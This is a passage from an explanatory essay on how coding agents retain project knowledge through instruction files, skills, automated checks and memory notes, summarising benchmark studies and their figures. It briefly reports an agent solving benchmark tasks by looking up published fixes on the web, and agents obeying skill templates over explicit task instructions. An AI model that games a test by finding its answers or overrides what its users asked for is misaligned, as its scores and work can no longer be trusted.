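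*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) used small generated programs to check whether agents in real projects followed individual instructions. The programs were run on the changes agents had made while each instruction was in force. Agents followed 54% of the 2,053 instructions every time, 37% never and 8% some of the time. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes to check, which pushes the figures towards all or nothing, but the pattern remained among instructions with at least five. If the pattern is real, a team could find out fairly quickly which of its rules have no effect.

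The measurements are rough, though. One of the researchers inspected a sample of the checking programs and found that 29% didn't correctly test the instruction. Some treated an example in the file as a strict requirement, which makes agents look less compliant than they were. Others reported success when they found nothing relevant, which makes agents look more compliant.

### What happens as rules multiply

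Each time an agent makes a mistake, someone can add a rule, so instruction files tend to grow. If an agent follows each of $N$ rules with probability $p$, and its failures are independent, the chance that it follows all of them is

$$P(\text{no rule broken}) = p^N.$$

Even a constant $p$ of 99% gives only a 67% chance of following all 40 rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) found that $p$ also seems to fall as rules are added. Five models wrote short essays given 10 to 160 rules, such as words to include or avoid, and a program checked every rule. The last column below shows the value of $p$ implied by Claude Sonnet 5's results.

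| Rules | Essays that broke no rule | Implied compliance per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 96.5% |
| 80 | 0% | Below about 95% |

If compliance with each rule had stayed as high as it was with 10 rules, about 77% of the essays with 40 rules would have followed every rule. By 80 rules, the share of essays that did so was at or near zero for all five models, whether the rules came as a list, a table or ordinary prose.

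Every rule for an essay applies at once, whereas a rule about database changes is irrelevant when an agent is editing a web page. Voria and colleagues found an average of 24 candidate instructions per file, many of which would be irrelevant to any one change. A team can also tolerate a few broken rules if none of them is serious. The more worrying result for software comes from *SWE-IF* (2025), in which most leading models met all the instructions less than half the time on coding tasks with three or more instructions. Those models are now more than a year old.

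Repeating the rules can help models follow them. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which users added requirements over a conversation of up to 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end raised compliance by 22 percentage points, which suggests that the models often could follow them but had trouble finding them. Scaffolding can reduce this problem by showing a rule again just before the agent needs it.

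### Whether instruction files improve the work

Following a rule doesn't necessarily lead to better software. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had already written instruction files. Each agent attempted every task with no file, with the developers' file and with a model-generated file. An attempt succeeded if its code passed hidden tests.

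The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, a difference that could easily be chance. The generated files lowered it by 2%, which could also be chance, and raised the cost by 23% because agents ran more tests and read more files.

The agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the rule file mentioned it and almost never otherwise, so they weren't ignoring the files. But descriptions of the project's layout, which agent makers recommend including, didn't help agents find the relevant code any sooner.

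Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller experiment with Claude Code and Codex and looked at why agents failed. Success rates were about the same with and without the instruction file:

| Agent | No guidance | Full file always in context | Project wiki to read as needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 15 tasks | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex, 17 tasks | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

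In the near misses, the agents had usually made a design or implementation mistake that no fact in the file would have prevented. For example, one task required a program to renew its login credentials before they expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a rejection.

One file, with a warning that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes, did save time. With the file in context, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 10 minutes sooner. The experiment was too small to rule out modest benefits, since it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point improvement.

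These results seem to be evidence against the usefulness of written rules, but they may be stronger evidence against the idea that agents lack project knowledge. If a file of project facts doesn't help, one explanation is that the agent can already get those facts from the code, as Amodei argued. The tests also can't measure some of what the files are meant to do. For example, a rule about naming functions can work without making any more tests pass.

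These studies also provide little evidence about the knowledge that Naur cared about. The files in Gloaguen and colleagues' sample averaged 641 words, which leaves room for build commands and conventions but hardly for an explanation of why a large system is designed the way it is.

### Skills written by people and by models

The results for skills are more favourable, at least in SkillsBench. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and scaffolding on 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without human-written skills. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On the 16 software engineering tasks, it rose from 37.6% to 49.2%, one of the smallest gains of any field, perhaps because models already have more knowledge of programming than of hydrology. One skill about replaying a language model's cache raised agents' pass rate from 1.9% to 94.4%.

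Short skills worked much better than exhaustive ones. Compact skills added 19 percentage points, while those written as comprehensive documentation added 0.7.

The average probably overstates the effect of a typical skill, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public software skills, each on ten tasks written to suit it. It ran every task with and without the skill, on four combinations of agent and model. The average share of checks passed was 76.6% without the skills and 76.9% with them, and 92 of the skills had no statistically significant effect.

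Among the exceptions, the best skill covered Viper, a library for reading a program's settings. It raised the score from 59.6% to 77.3%, because agents without it wrote their own code half the time instead of adding the library. The worst skill covered asyncio, a standard Python module for running tasks that spend much of their time waiting, and it lowered the score by 17 points. Agents followed its templates even when the task explicitly asked for something else, such as putting files in a particular place.

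A skill that helps one agent can harm another. Cheng and colleagues found that on 37% of tasks, the same skills improved results for some combinations of model and scaffolding and worsened them for others. A team that switches models may therefore have to retest its skills.

Agents also have to pick the right skill. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance fell substantially when agents chose which skills to load, and fell again when irrelevant skills were mixed in. But Li and colleagues found that agents usually opened the relevant skill, so this problem may depend on the scaffolding and how many skills are available.

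### Turning a rule into a check

The case for rules as a substitute for learning is strongest for executable rules, such as tests. An agent can lose track of a written rule in a crowded context or fail to apply it at the right moment, but a failing test reveals the mistake even then. The test also works equally well in the hundredth session, with a new model, and for a human colleague who never read the instruction file.

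*TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that tries to turn a user's corrections to an agent into checks. If a program can decide whether the agent complied with a rule, the system writes that program. If the rule needs interpretation, another language model checks compliance. The system keeps a clear rule as written guidance when it can't produce a reliable check, and leaves a rule inactive when its meaning is unclear. Before using a check, the system tests it on examples where the agent complies, where it violates the rule, and where the rule doesn't apply.

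*Reels-RSI* (2026) uses a similar method for an agent that makes videos by writing code. Each rule comes with bad examples that must fail the check and good ones that must pass. Only mistakes visible in the program's text can become rules. Tests of the running program can catch more kinds of mistakes, but somebody has to know what to test.

The figures from Voria and colleagues give a rough idea of how much of an ordinary instruction file could become checks. They classed 44% of the instructions as ones whose results would be visible in the finished files. An instruction to run the linter, for example, is perfectly clear but leaves no trace there. Their system produced an accepted checking program for 63% of the visible ones, and about 71% of those programs were correct. Multiplying gives

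$$0.44 \times 0.63 \times 0.71 \approx 0.20,$$

or about one instruction in five. A fairly small model wrote the programs, so a stronger one would probably manage more. Checks that watch the agent's actions, as well as its finished files, could also cover instructions like running the linter.

### Three rules for the messaging library

Suppose the developer who repaired the private messaging library wants to pass on what she learned. She writes three rules, each in a different form:

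1. In the instruction file: "Code that answers a web page must not send messages directly. Save the message to the database and let the background program send it, because sending can block while the queue is full."
2. As an automatic test: switch off the receiver, start sending 3,000 messages, switch the receiver back on, and fail unless every message arrives.
3. As a skill, with the description "Use when messages go missing": slow down the receiver and count the messages at both ends before investigating the database.

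The test would have caught the original fault. The old library would have kept 1,000 of the messages for a retry and discarded the rest. Here is how the three rules fare against some later problems:

| Later problem | Instruction file | Test | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent builds an order page that sends messages directly and would freeze during a sale | Prevents it, if the agent complies | Misses it | Misses it |
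| An agent speeds up the library by discarding messages when the queue is full | Misses it | Catches it before release | Would shorten the search if the fault got through |
| A nightly report locks the list of orders, then waits on a full queue | Misses it, because the report isn't a web page | Misses it | Misses it |
| The receiver pays a refund but its confirmation gets lost, so the library sends the message again and the customer gets paid twice | Misses it | Misses it, because every message still arrives | Misses it, because nothing is missing |
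| A new firewall blocks messages from one warehouse | Misses it | Misses it | Shortens the search, if the agent opens it |

The rules work well against problems the developer has already seen. They work less well against related problems, where a rule that gives a reason is more useful than a bare prohibition. An agent that considered the reason in the first rule might realize that the nightly report could block too.

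The agent can also rely on what the model learned in pretraining. Engineers have known about duplicate messages for decades, so a good model may well give each refund a unique number and ignore repeats without being told to. Written rules mainly have to cover what is specific to the company, which is much less than everything a competent developer knows.

Rules also go out of date, and an outdated rule is less likely to be noticed than an outdated test. Suppose a year later the library's maintainers change it to store extra messages on disk, so senders never have to wait. The first rule is now unnecessary, but nothing fails, and agents keep building a background program for every new page. The test is still correct because it checks for the outcome everyone wants. If the maintainers had changed that outcome, say by deliberately dropping old messages, the test would have failed and somebody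 would have had to look at it.

Conflicts between rules are harder to catch. Another team might add a rule against background programs on small internal pages. An agent building an internal page that sends messages then can't follow both rules. In a small experiment by Huang and colleagues, models generally followed system prompts, instruction files and user requests over descriptions of tools and skills when these contradicted each other. This gives some idea of which rule a model will follow when the two are in different places, but not when they are in the same file.

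### What people can't write down in advance

The philosopher Michael Polanyi held that people know more than they can tell. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but can't explain how they do it well enough for a stranger to do the same. If much of a developer's skill is like this, instruction files will leave that part out.

For example, the developer has a sense of when a small mismatch in the message counts matters. She could write the rule "investigate any difference above 0.1%", but she would ignore a larger difference during a planned restart and worry about a smaller one if all the missing messages came from the same warehouse. She can state each exception once she thinks of it, but she may not think of it until the case arises.

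Polanyi's point is weaker against language models than it first appears. Models have learned many skills from examples, such as telling readable code from confusing code, without anyone stating the rules. The developer could likewise save 50 old incidents, with her verdict on each, for the model to learn from in context. His point is strongest where the judgement is specific to one company and there are few past cases to show the model.

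Edward Yang's *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* makes a related argument that holds even if the relevant knowledge can be stated. Yang imagines asking an agent for a simple calculator and also getting crash reporting and usage tracking, which would be absurd. But if the program were going to be released to the public, leaving out automatic tests would be negligent. A senior engineer works out which situation applies without being told.

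A senior engineer who joins a large company doesn't start by writing code. She reads documents, talks to people, takes on small tasks and watches colleagues deal with emergencies. Yang considers three ways an agent might get the same knowledge:

- People could write it all down, but they would have to do so again for every project.
- They could write general instructions for how to gather it. These would be reusable, but generic advice is less useful, and the agent might need to interview people.
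- The agent could learn continually by working on the project. Even then it would have to wait for events, because nobody can learn from releasing a feature until they have released it.

The last point limits every kind of learner. Even an agent that updated its weights every night would have to wait for the sale to find out whether the refund page kept working. So Yang's argument shows that someone has to gather experience over time, but not that the experience has to be stored in the weights. Yang also expects the length of tasks that agents can complete, as measured by METR, to stop following its trend once tasks need more context than scaffolding can supply as the agent works.

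It is also hard to know in advance which lessons are worth writing down. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) examined 464 rules that a company had extracted from code review comments and put into use. A rule's properties when it was introduced only weakly predicted whether it would later produce a comment that the system showed to developers. A team can write many rules and delete those that never apply, but in the meantime agents have to work with a longer list.

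### Who has done the learning

Rules can improve an agent's results without the agent learning anything. One person wrote all three rules for the messaging library after spending two days on the wrong track, and the agent benefits from what she learned. If she leaves and nobody replaces her, the agent will keep following her rules, but nobody will add new ones.

A company could measure how much its agents benefit from what people keep learning by testing them with the current rules, with the rules from a year ago, and with no rules. If the agents solved 80%, 72% and 70% of a new set of tasks, respectively, the current rules would add 10 percentage points, 8 of them from what people learned and wrote down during the year. The experiments on instruction files and skills only compare guidance with no guidance, so they can't separate the benefit of recent updates from that of the older rules.

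For a company that only wants working software, it may not matter much where the learning happens. A developer can spend an afternoon writing rules that thousands of sessions will use, which takes far less effort than having each new employee repeat her mistake. If "a system that learns" can include the people who maintain the rules, then a fixed-weight agent and an attentive team together satisfy the argument's conclusion. This conclusion is much weaker than the one the argument's defenders want, because the agent still depends on people for the learning that those defenders say it can't do.

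In SkillsBench, Li and colleagues had the agent write its own skills before attempting each task on three of the combinations. It scored 8 to 12 percentage points lower than with no skills, while skills written by people added 18 to 25 points on the same combinations. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, and sometimes their instructions were wrong but written with confidence.

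But those agents wrote their skills before doing the work, and the developer couldn't have written her three rules on her first day either. A fairer comparison would let the agent spend two days pursuing a wrong approach, as she did, before writing its skills.

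## Notes and memory that coding agents keep between tasks

Most coding agents can write notes after finishing a task. An agent that has just traced the cause of lost messages, for example, can note which causes it ruled out, which command exposed the fault, and where in the library the limit is. If such notes help with later tasks, an agent with fixed weights can learn from its work without a person writing its rules.

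### How a lesson gets from one task to the next

Suppose an agent has found and repaired the full queue in the private messaging library. The scaffolding records every command, output and edit in the session. A model, often the same one, reads the record and tries to work out what helped and what wasted time. It then writes a short note: the queue holds 1,000 failed messages, a full queue now makes the sender wait, and a test with 3,000 messages checks for losses. If the store already has a note that the library discards messages under load, the model should correct it at this point.

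A month later, someone asks for the refund service. The scaffolding searches the notes and puts a few of them in the context window. Many systems convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and pick the notes whose embeddings are closest to the request's. A request for a refund page isn't very similar in meaning to a note about queue capacity, so the search could easily miss the note that matters most. Even if the search finds it, the agent still has to work out that the page could freeze during a sale.

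### What different methods keep

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared the first four methods in this table.

| Method | What the agent keeps | What reaches a later task | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | The complete record of earlier tasks | All of it, until the window is full | Every task adds to the cost of the next |
| Notepad | One set of notes, which the agent keeps rewriting | The whole notepad | The agent has to guess what will matter |
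| Retrieval by similarity (Mem0) | Many short facts, which a program extracts at each step | The ten closest matches | A useful fact may not resemble the request |
| Evolving playbook (ACE) | A collection of lessons, updated after each task | The playbook | The updates are expensive |
| Lessons from past commits | Differences between the agent's attempts and the developers' real changes | A skill file | The project needs a history of good changes |
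| Reorganisation between sessions ("dreaming") | A cleaned-up version of older notes | Whatever the agent opens | The clean-up may remove a detail that matters later |

*Learning to Commit* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the fifth method, which shows the agent the right answer, something most reflection lacks. The agent receives the code as it stood before an old commit (a recorded change to a project) and a description of what the developers wanted. It attempts the change, sees what the developers did, and adds, corrects or removes entries in its skill file. For example, if it wrote a new function where the developers had used an existing one, it can note the existing one.

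One experiment tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a single private project, with 24 past commits to learn from and seven later ones as the test. The agent had the same tools with and without the skill file. The experiment had four versions, which differed in which past commits the agent used and how it went through them. The files the agent edited overlapped with those the developers had edited by 71% to 81% with the skill file and by 61% to 72% without it.

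The largest gain, 19 percentage points, came from the version in which the agent without a skill file scored lowest. That agent had no skill file in any version, so its four scores presumably differed by chance, and the average gain of about 10 points is more reliable. The scores measure how closely the agent's changes resembled the developers' changes, not whether its code worked. People also supplied all 24 answers, so the agent was learning from people as well as from its own mistakes.

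Anthropic offers several of the parts needed for agent memory. Its *Memory tool* keeps notes outside the context window, on the developer's own infrastructure. *Using agent memory* explains that in Anthropic's hosted service, each note has a path, like a file, and every change creates a permanent version. So a developer can see what the agent wrote and restore an earlier version.

In May 2026 Anthropic added "dreaming", which its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes as a scheduled process that looks for patterns in past sessions and notes. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new Dreaming feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, the process reads an existing set of notes and up to 100 sessions, then writes a new set without duplicates or outdated entries and leaves the original unchanged.

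Reading many sessions together could help with the rare faults that compaction tends to omit, since one puzzling error in each of five sessions may form a pattern. But dreaming can identify an outdated note only if the sessions or other notes contain evidence of the change. If the library's maintainers changed it last night, the old note will stay in memory until an agent runs into the difference.

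In September 2025, Anthropic reported that its memory tool, combined with automatic removal of old material from the context, improved results on an internal search test by 39%. The test involved long searches, not programming, and the figure doesn't separate the effect of the memory tool from that of the removal.

### How Continual Learning Bench measures learning

Most coding benchmarks use unrelated tasks, so even a perfect memory would be of little use on them. Continual Learning Bench, released in June 2026, has 301 tasks in six sequences. The tasks in each sequence share a hidden structure that the model can't know from pretraining, but earlier tasks give clues to it. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

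According to Asawa and colleagues, earlier benchmarks leave out more of this. SWE-Bench-CL puts programming tasks in chronological order, but its pass-or-fail score leaves strong models little room to improve. SkillLearnBench organises its tasks around skills its designers named in advance, so the agent doesn't have to discover what there is to learn.

In the newer benchmark's database sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews in a database whose layout it hasn't seen. The designers gave the tables and columns obscure names, such as g2_reviews for the table of electronics reviews and vrf for the column that records whether a purchase was verified. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for the other products.

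For each question, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries. A correct answer scores

$$1 - \frac{\text{queries used}}{15},$$

and a wrong answer scores zero. When question 8 asks how many electronics purchases were verified, an agent that remembers the names needs one query and scores 0.93. An agent starting fresh might need three, for a score of 0.80.

After question 20, the designers change the database. They add a column with updated electronics prices but leave the old one in place. They also rename one table, split some dates into years and months, and fill in a new column for only 70% of the rows. A query based on an old note about prices will still run and return a believable number, so the agent gets no error message showing that the note is out of date.

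The benchmark finds each system's gain by running it with its experience and again with a fresh start for every task. To compare sequences with different scoring scales, it then divides the gain by the room for improvement:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{without}}}{s_{\text{max}} - s_{\text{without}}}.$$

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its normalised gain is

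$$\frac{0.55 - 0.40}{1 - 0.40} = \frac{0.15}{0.60} = 0.25.$$

Experience produced a quarter of the possible improvement. The measure can overstate the progress of systems that start with high scores, since going from 0.90 to 0.95 would give a normalised gain of 0.50 with a third as much raw improvement.

### What Continual Learning Bench found

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window had the highest normalised gain, 25.4%. The table shows the results for the two models that Asawa and colleagues tested with several methods. The score column is scaled so that GPT-5.4 without experience gets 0% and the maximum is 100%.

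| Model | Method | Score | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with compaction | 19.0% | 23.9% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5% | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex, with compaction | 6.6% | 14.6% | $27 |
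| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 4.6% | 8.6% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14 |

Full history had the best score with both models and cost less than most of the alternatives. Its advantage on gain is less clear, because Mem0 matched it on GPT-5.4 and the margins of error were often several points either way. In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page showed Mem0 slightly ahead of full history on gain, 22.4% to 18.9%, but still behind on score.

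Keeping the full history also works better here than it would in a long job, because most of these sequences have only tens of tasks. After two years on a project, an agent would have to leave most of its history out of the context window.

The six sequences differ widely from one another, which the average does not show. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the formula to the totals that Asawa and colleagues published.

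| Sequence | What a learner could discover | Gain, top system | Average gain, all 12 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 yearly sales forecasts for a furniture chain | Growth rates for each type of product and city | 71% | 52% |
| 40 database questions | Table names, units and oddities | 25% | 23% |
| 90 radio scans | Which channels belong to transmitters that sometimes go silent | 24% | 21% |
| 19 software bugs | Where the code is and how to test it | 23% | 6% |
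| 20 datasets from medical studies | Which factors affect survival from an invented disease | 7% | −4% |
| 120 poker hands | The fixed habits of three types of opponent | 3% | −2% |

Sales forecasting accounts for almost half of the top system's average. Without it, the remaining five sequences average about 16%.

Asawa and colleagues call the gain on software bugs minimal. This is fair for the 12 systems taken together, four of which did worse with experience than without it. But the top system gained 23%, close to its gains on the database and the radio scans.

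The software figures are also noisy. Four of the methods used GPT-5.4 in similar setups, so they should have scored about the same without any experience. Instead, their totals for the 19 bugs ranged from 8.1 to 10.0, a difference larger than most of the gains. Each system ran without experience only once, so an unlucky score on that run could make a memory system look good.

Experience probably helps most when the agent can't recover the information any other way. In the sales sequence, the company deletes each year's data, so only an agent that saved the earlier figures can compare years. In the software sequence, the agent can reread the whole project each time. Amodei made this argument about coding, and it may explain why notes add less there.

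The benchmark doesn't yet show how much people would learn from the same sequences, though Snorkel AI is working on human results for some of them. The newest model on the leaderboard in late November was Claude Opus 4.7, which is several generations old. Newer models might do much better, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

### Memory on successive coding tasks

The benchmark has only 19 coding tasks. Four studies looked at coding in more detail, and each changed something different: *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), *CoReMem* (Li, Verma and colleagues, 2026), *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), and *Enhancing Software Engineering Through Closed-Loop Memory Optimization* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system called MemOp.

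| Study | Coding model | Compared with | Held fixed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code | No memory | The model, the scaffolding and the finished notes | On tasks the agent usually failed, success rose from 35.3% to as much as 42.6% |
| Li, Verma and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B | The untrained models with no memory | The test tasks and scaffolding, but not the weights | 41% more tasks resolved per token |
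| Cheng, Du and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-Next | The same notes, given to every task | The weights, the notes and the programs the model wrote | Average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816 |
| Guo and colleagues | Devstral Small and Qwen3-Coder-30B | No memory | The coding model, but not the model that writes the notes | Up to 3 percentage points more tasks solved |

The 41% figure comes from coding models that Li, Verma and colleagues trained to use the notes, which changed the models' weights. They used ChainSWE, a benchmark made of chains of tasks in which each task starts from the code left by the previous one. Without the training, the same kind of notes changed the number of tasks resolved per token by −16%, +11% and +5% on the three models, an average of zero. The 41% figure also includes the effect of everything else the training improved. The 27-billion-weight model went from solving 21.0%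 of tasks to 25.7%, and about half of that gain came from having the notes.

Their study is more useful for showing what a good note contains. They divided the record of each finished task into seven parts and gave it to the agent for the next task, leaving out one part at a time. The next task took more steps when they left out the commands the agent had run or the code it had read, but not when they left out its reasoning.

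The notes contained mainly file locations and commands for running tests. They were 6% as long as the full record and saved just as many steps. With these notes, and with its weights frozen, the 27-billion-parameter model took 10% fewer steps and solved 23.4% of tasks. With ReasoningBank, a method that saves general strategies, the same frozen model solved 25.2% but used more than twice as many tokens.

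Chen and colleagues used 344 bug fixes and features from real Python projects. For each one, they collected earlier tasks from the same project and had engineers check their relevance. An agent worked through the earlier tasks in order, and a memory system recorded notes. The researchers then froze the notes and had the agent attempt the final task three times.

The researchers also had to stop the agent from looking up answers. It solved 93% of the tasks with unrestricted web access and no memory, often by finding the published fix. It solved 73% after they blocked those sources.

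Notes helped on the 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, but did slight harm on a sample of the 211 that it usually solved. When the history mixed relevant and irrelevant tasks, five memory systems raised average success on the hard group from 35.3% to 38.8% and lowered it on the easy group from 94.0% to 93.5%. Weighting the two groups by size gives an overall change of

$$\frac{133 \times 3.5 - 211 \times 0.5}{344} \approx 1.0$$

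percentage point. The decline on the easy group is small enough to be chance, and the best system, an add-on called Claude-Mem, did better than this average. But a study that looked only at the hard tasks would make memory seem more useful than it is in ordinary work, where agents already solve most of what they attempt.

Cheng, Du and colleagues studied when to show the agent a note, using small programs with nine types of fault. In eight runs, the model wrote one accepted note, about handling the first and last items in a list. The average score was 0.775 with no notes, 0.713 when the note was shown for every type of fault, and 0.816 when it was shown only for the type that produced it. The improvement over having no notes was therefore 0.041, and the rest of the rise from 0.713 to 0.816 reversed the harm from showing the note for every type of fault.

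The two scores come from setups that differed only in the choice of when to use the note, so this is unusually clean evidence. But the system already had the correct label for each fault's type. In a longer experiment, it scored 0.848 with correct labels, 0.810 when it had to predict the type itself, and 0.793 with no notes. With a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, notes made no clear difference.

The longer experiment also showed a limit on how much the agent kept learning. Across 27 runs it saved 63 notes, each the first for its type of fault. It returned 17 times to a type it already had a note for, but never produced a replacement good enough to accept.

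In MemOp, Guo and colleagues trained a model to write more helpful notes. They had it write several notes about a finished task, let the agent retry the task with each one, and trained the model to produce notes like those that helped. A note counted as helpful only if it improved at least one of ten measures and worsened none.

Models trained to write notes raised the agent's success rate by up to 5.25 percentage points when it reused a note immediately and by up to 3 points when notes carried over from task to task. When notes carried over, small models without this training lowered the success rate by 2.5 to 5.25 points, while Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model also without the training, raised it by 1.25 points. Evidently, a bad note can leave an agent worse off than having no note, and some models lack the skill to summarise a session well.

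Notes from one kind of programming can help with another. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini notes taken only from benchmarks other than the one being tested. General advice, such as inspecting a program's interfaces before editing it, raised the model's average score across six benchmarks from 0.523 to 0.560. Raw records of commands and outputs helped less and lowered two of the six scores.

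This fits with the ChainSWE results if the right level of detail depends on how similar the new task is to the one the lesson came from. A file location is very useful for fixing the next bug in the same project but useless in other projects. Advice such as "Check how the existing code handles this first" applies almost anywhere but saves less time.

### How notes go wrong

Wrong ideas can last a long time once an agent has recorded them. In the database sequence, Asawa and colleagues found that models often kept mistaken early beliefs even after learning that their answers were wrong. Every later query builds on the belief, so the agent may attribute a wrong answer to the query rather than to the belief.

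Agents can also overreact to the latest result. In the sales sequence, one agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. Its score fell slightly, from 0.945 to 0.936. Although it had years of figures to draw on, it responded to this one drop by deciding that it had underestimated demand, and it forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years.

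Misapplied lessons are probably the most serious problem for programming. Chen and colleagues read failed attempts on tasks that the agent had solved every time without memory, and found 115 cases in which a note had visibly misled it. Most often, the agent applied an earlier solution to the wrong component or at the wrong stage, even though it had found the right files. In other cases, the earlier solution relied on conditions that no longer held, or the agent changed more than the task required. Least often, the agent kept following a note after test results had contradicted it.

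A correct lesson can do harm when it is applied to a different kind of fault. Cheng, Du and colleagues found that the note about first and last items raised scores by 0.398 on the faults it addressed but lowered them by 0.461 on faults involving missing values. The agent had tested the note before saving it, but only on the first kind of fault, because it hadn't yet encountered the other kind.

A more basic difficulty with reflecting on failed attempts is that the agent may not know why it failed. Suppose messages go missing, and the agent suspects the database and raises a time limit there. The losses stop, but only because the sale has ended. The agent then writes a note recommending a higher time limit. When the losses return, it follows the note and changes the database again. If another sale ends soon afterward, the note will seem even more reliable.

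Li, Xu and colleagues criticize SWE-Bench-CL because its agents reflect without seeing a correct solution. Their method avoids this by showing the agent what the developers did. Tests can also help, but only if they would fail when the lesson is wrong. For example, a test that sends five messages can't check a lesson about the time limit, because it would pass whatever the limit was.

Agents sometimes fail to use relevant information that is available to them. In the medical sequence, one agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. The current study lacked the data to define 28 of them, though earlier studies had included it. The agent decided that those 28 groups belonged to another study and gave them all the same three numbers. Better storage wouldn't have fixed this, because the agent didn't recognize that the earlier data was relevant.

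Training can make agents more selective about which notes they follow. Li, Verma and colleagues included training sessions with notes from the wrong project, so that a model that followed every note would lose reward. When they also gave extra credit to the steps that used a note, a misplaced note added 0.3 steps to the 27-billion-parameter model's work, down from 2.1. This training happens before deployment and changes how the model treats notes in general, while learning a particular company's lessons in the weights is a separate problem.

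### Saving steps and solving harder tasks

In many of these results, an agent counts as better if it does the same work in fewer steps. Saving steps is worth money, but it doesn't show that the agent needed to remember anything to do the job. For example, if an agent can find the tests in ten minutes on its own, a note with their location only saves those ten minutes.

The software score in Continual Learning Bench combines the two. An agent gets up to 40 steps for each bug, and a correct repair earns

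$$1 - \frac{\text{steps} - 1}{40}.$$

Cutting a repair from 11 steps to 5 raises the score by 0.15, from 0.75 to 0.90. The score rises by the same amount, from 0 to 0.15, when the agent takes 35 steps to solve a bug it previously couldn't solve.

Whether a note helps an agent complete a task or only saves time can also depend on the query limit. Suppose an agent needs 12 queries to learn a database's layout and 5 more to answer a question. With a limit of 15, it succeeds only if it already has notes on the layout. With a limit of 20, it succeeds either way, and the notes only save time. A company could therefore get the same success without notes by paying to raise the limit from 15 queries to 20.

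An agent can take fewer steps and still fail more often. When Chen and colleagues gave the agent complete records of earlier tasks instead of notes, it took about 34% fewer steps than with no memory, mostly because it searched and read less. But with the longest histories, its success rate on tasks it could usually do fell from 94% to 90%. There were only 50 such tasks, so the drop could be chance, but it is also consistent with the agent sometimes copying an old approach when it should have looked at the code again.

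The best evidence that memory can do more than save time comes from 68 tasks in the same study. Without memory, the agent had failed each task in at least five of six attempts, including all three used for comparison. With notes or full records from earlier tasks, it solved between 8% and 14% of them, depending on the system and the history. Some of this is probably luck, since an agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail it three times in a row 73% of the time. But the share of tests for the requested new behaviour that the agent passed also rose, from 18% to between 23% and 29%, so its unsuccessful attempts had improved too.

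The agent had usually found the right files without help. The notes mainly improved the changes it made to those files, and some earlier tasks had the same underlying cause or included code it could reuse. The developer did something similar when she applied her knowledge of the queue to the refund service. The result supports step 2 of the argument, because experience from earlier tasks made some later ones possible. It also counts against step 3, because the agent's weights did not change.

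## Changing a model's weights after deployment

An agent has to load its notes back into the context window before they can help. Training what it learned into the weights would avoid this. The mechanics are simple because, as Goedecke points out, a developer could keep running its existing training process on whatever users send in. But a model that trained every night on the day's work would probably get worse because of catastrophic forgetting.

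### How a second task overwrites the first

A model with two weights predicts $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. In task A, the input is always (1, 0) and the right answer is 2. In task B, the input is always (1, 1) and the right answer is 6. If both weights start at 0, training on task A raises the first to 2 and leaves the second at 0, because the second input is 0. Training on task B then raises both weights by the same amount until they add up to 6.

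| Stage | Weights | Answer on A (should be 2) | Answer on B (should be 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 2 and 0 | 2 | 2 |
| After training on B | 4 and 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A solution to both | 2 and 4 | 2 | 6 |

The model has forgotten task A, although some settings of its weights would solve both tasks. Training on task B did not steer the model toward them because it measured only the error on task B.

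Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, adds a penalty for moving the weights that earlier tasks depend on:

$$L(w) = L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w^*_{A,i})^2$$

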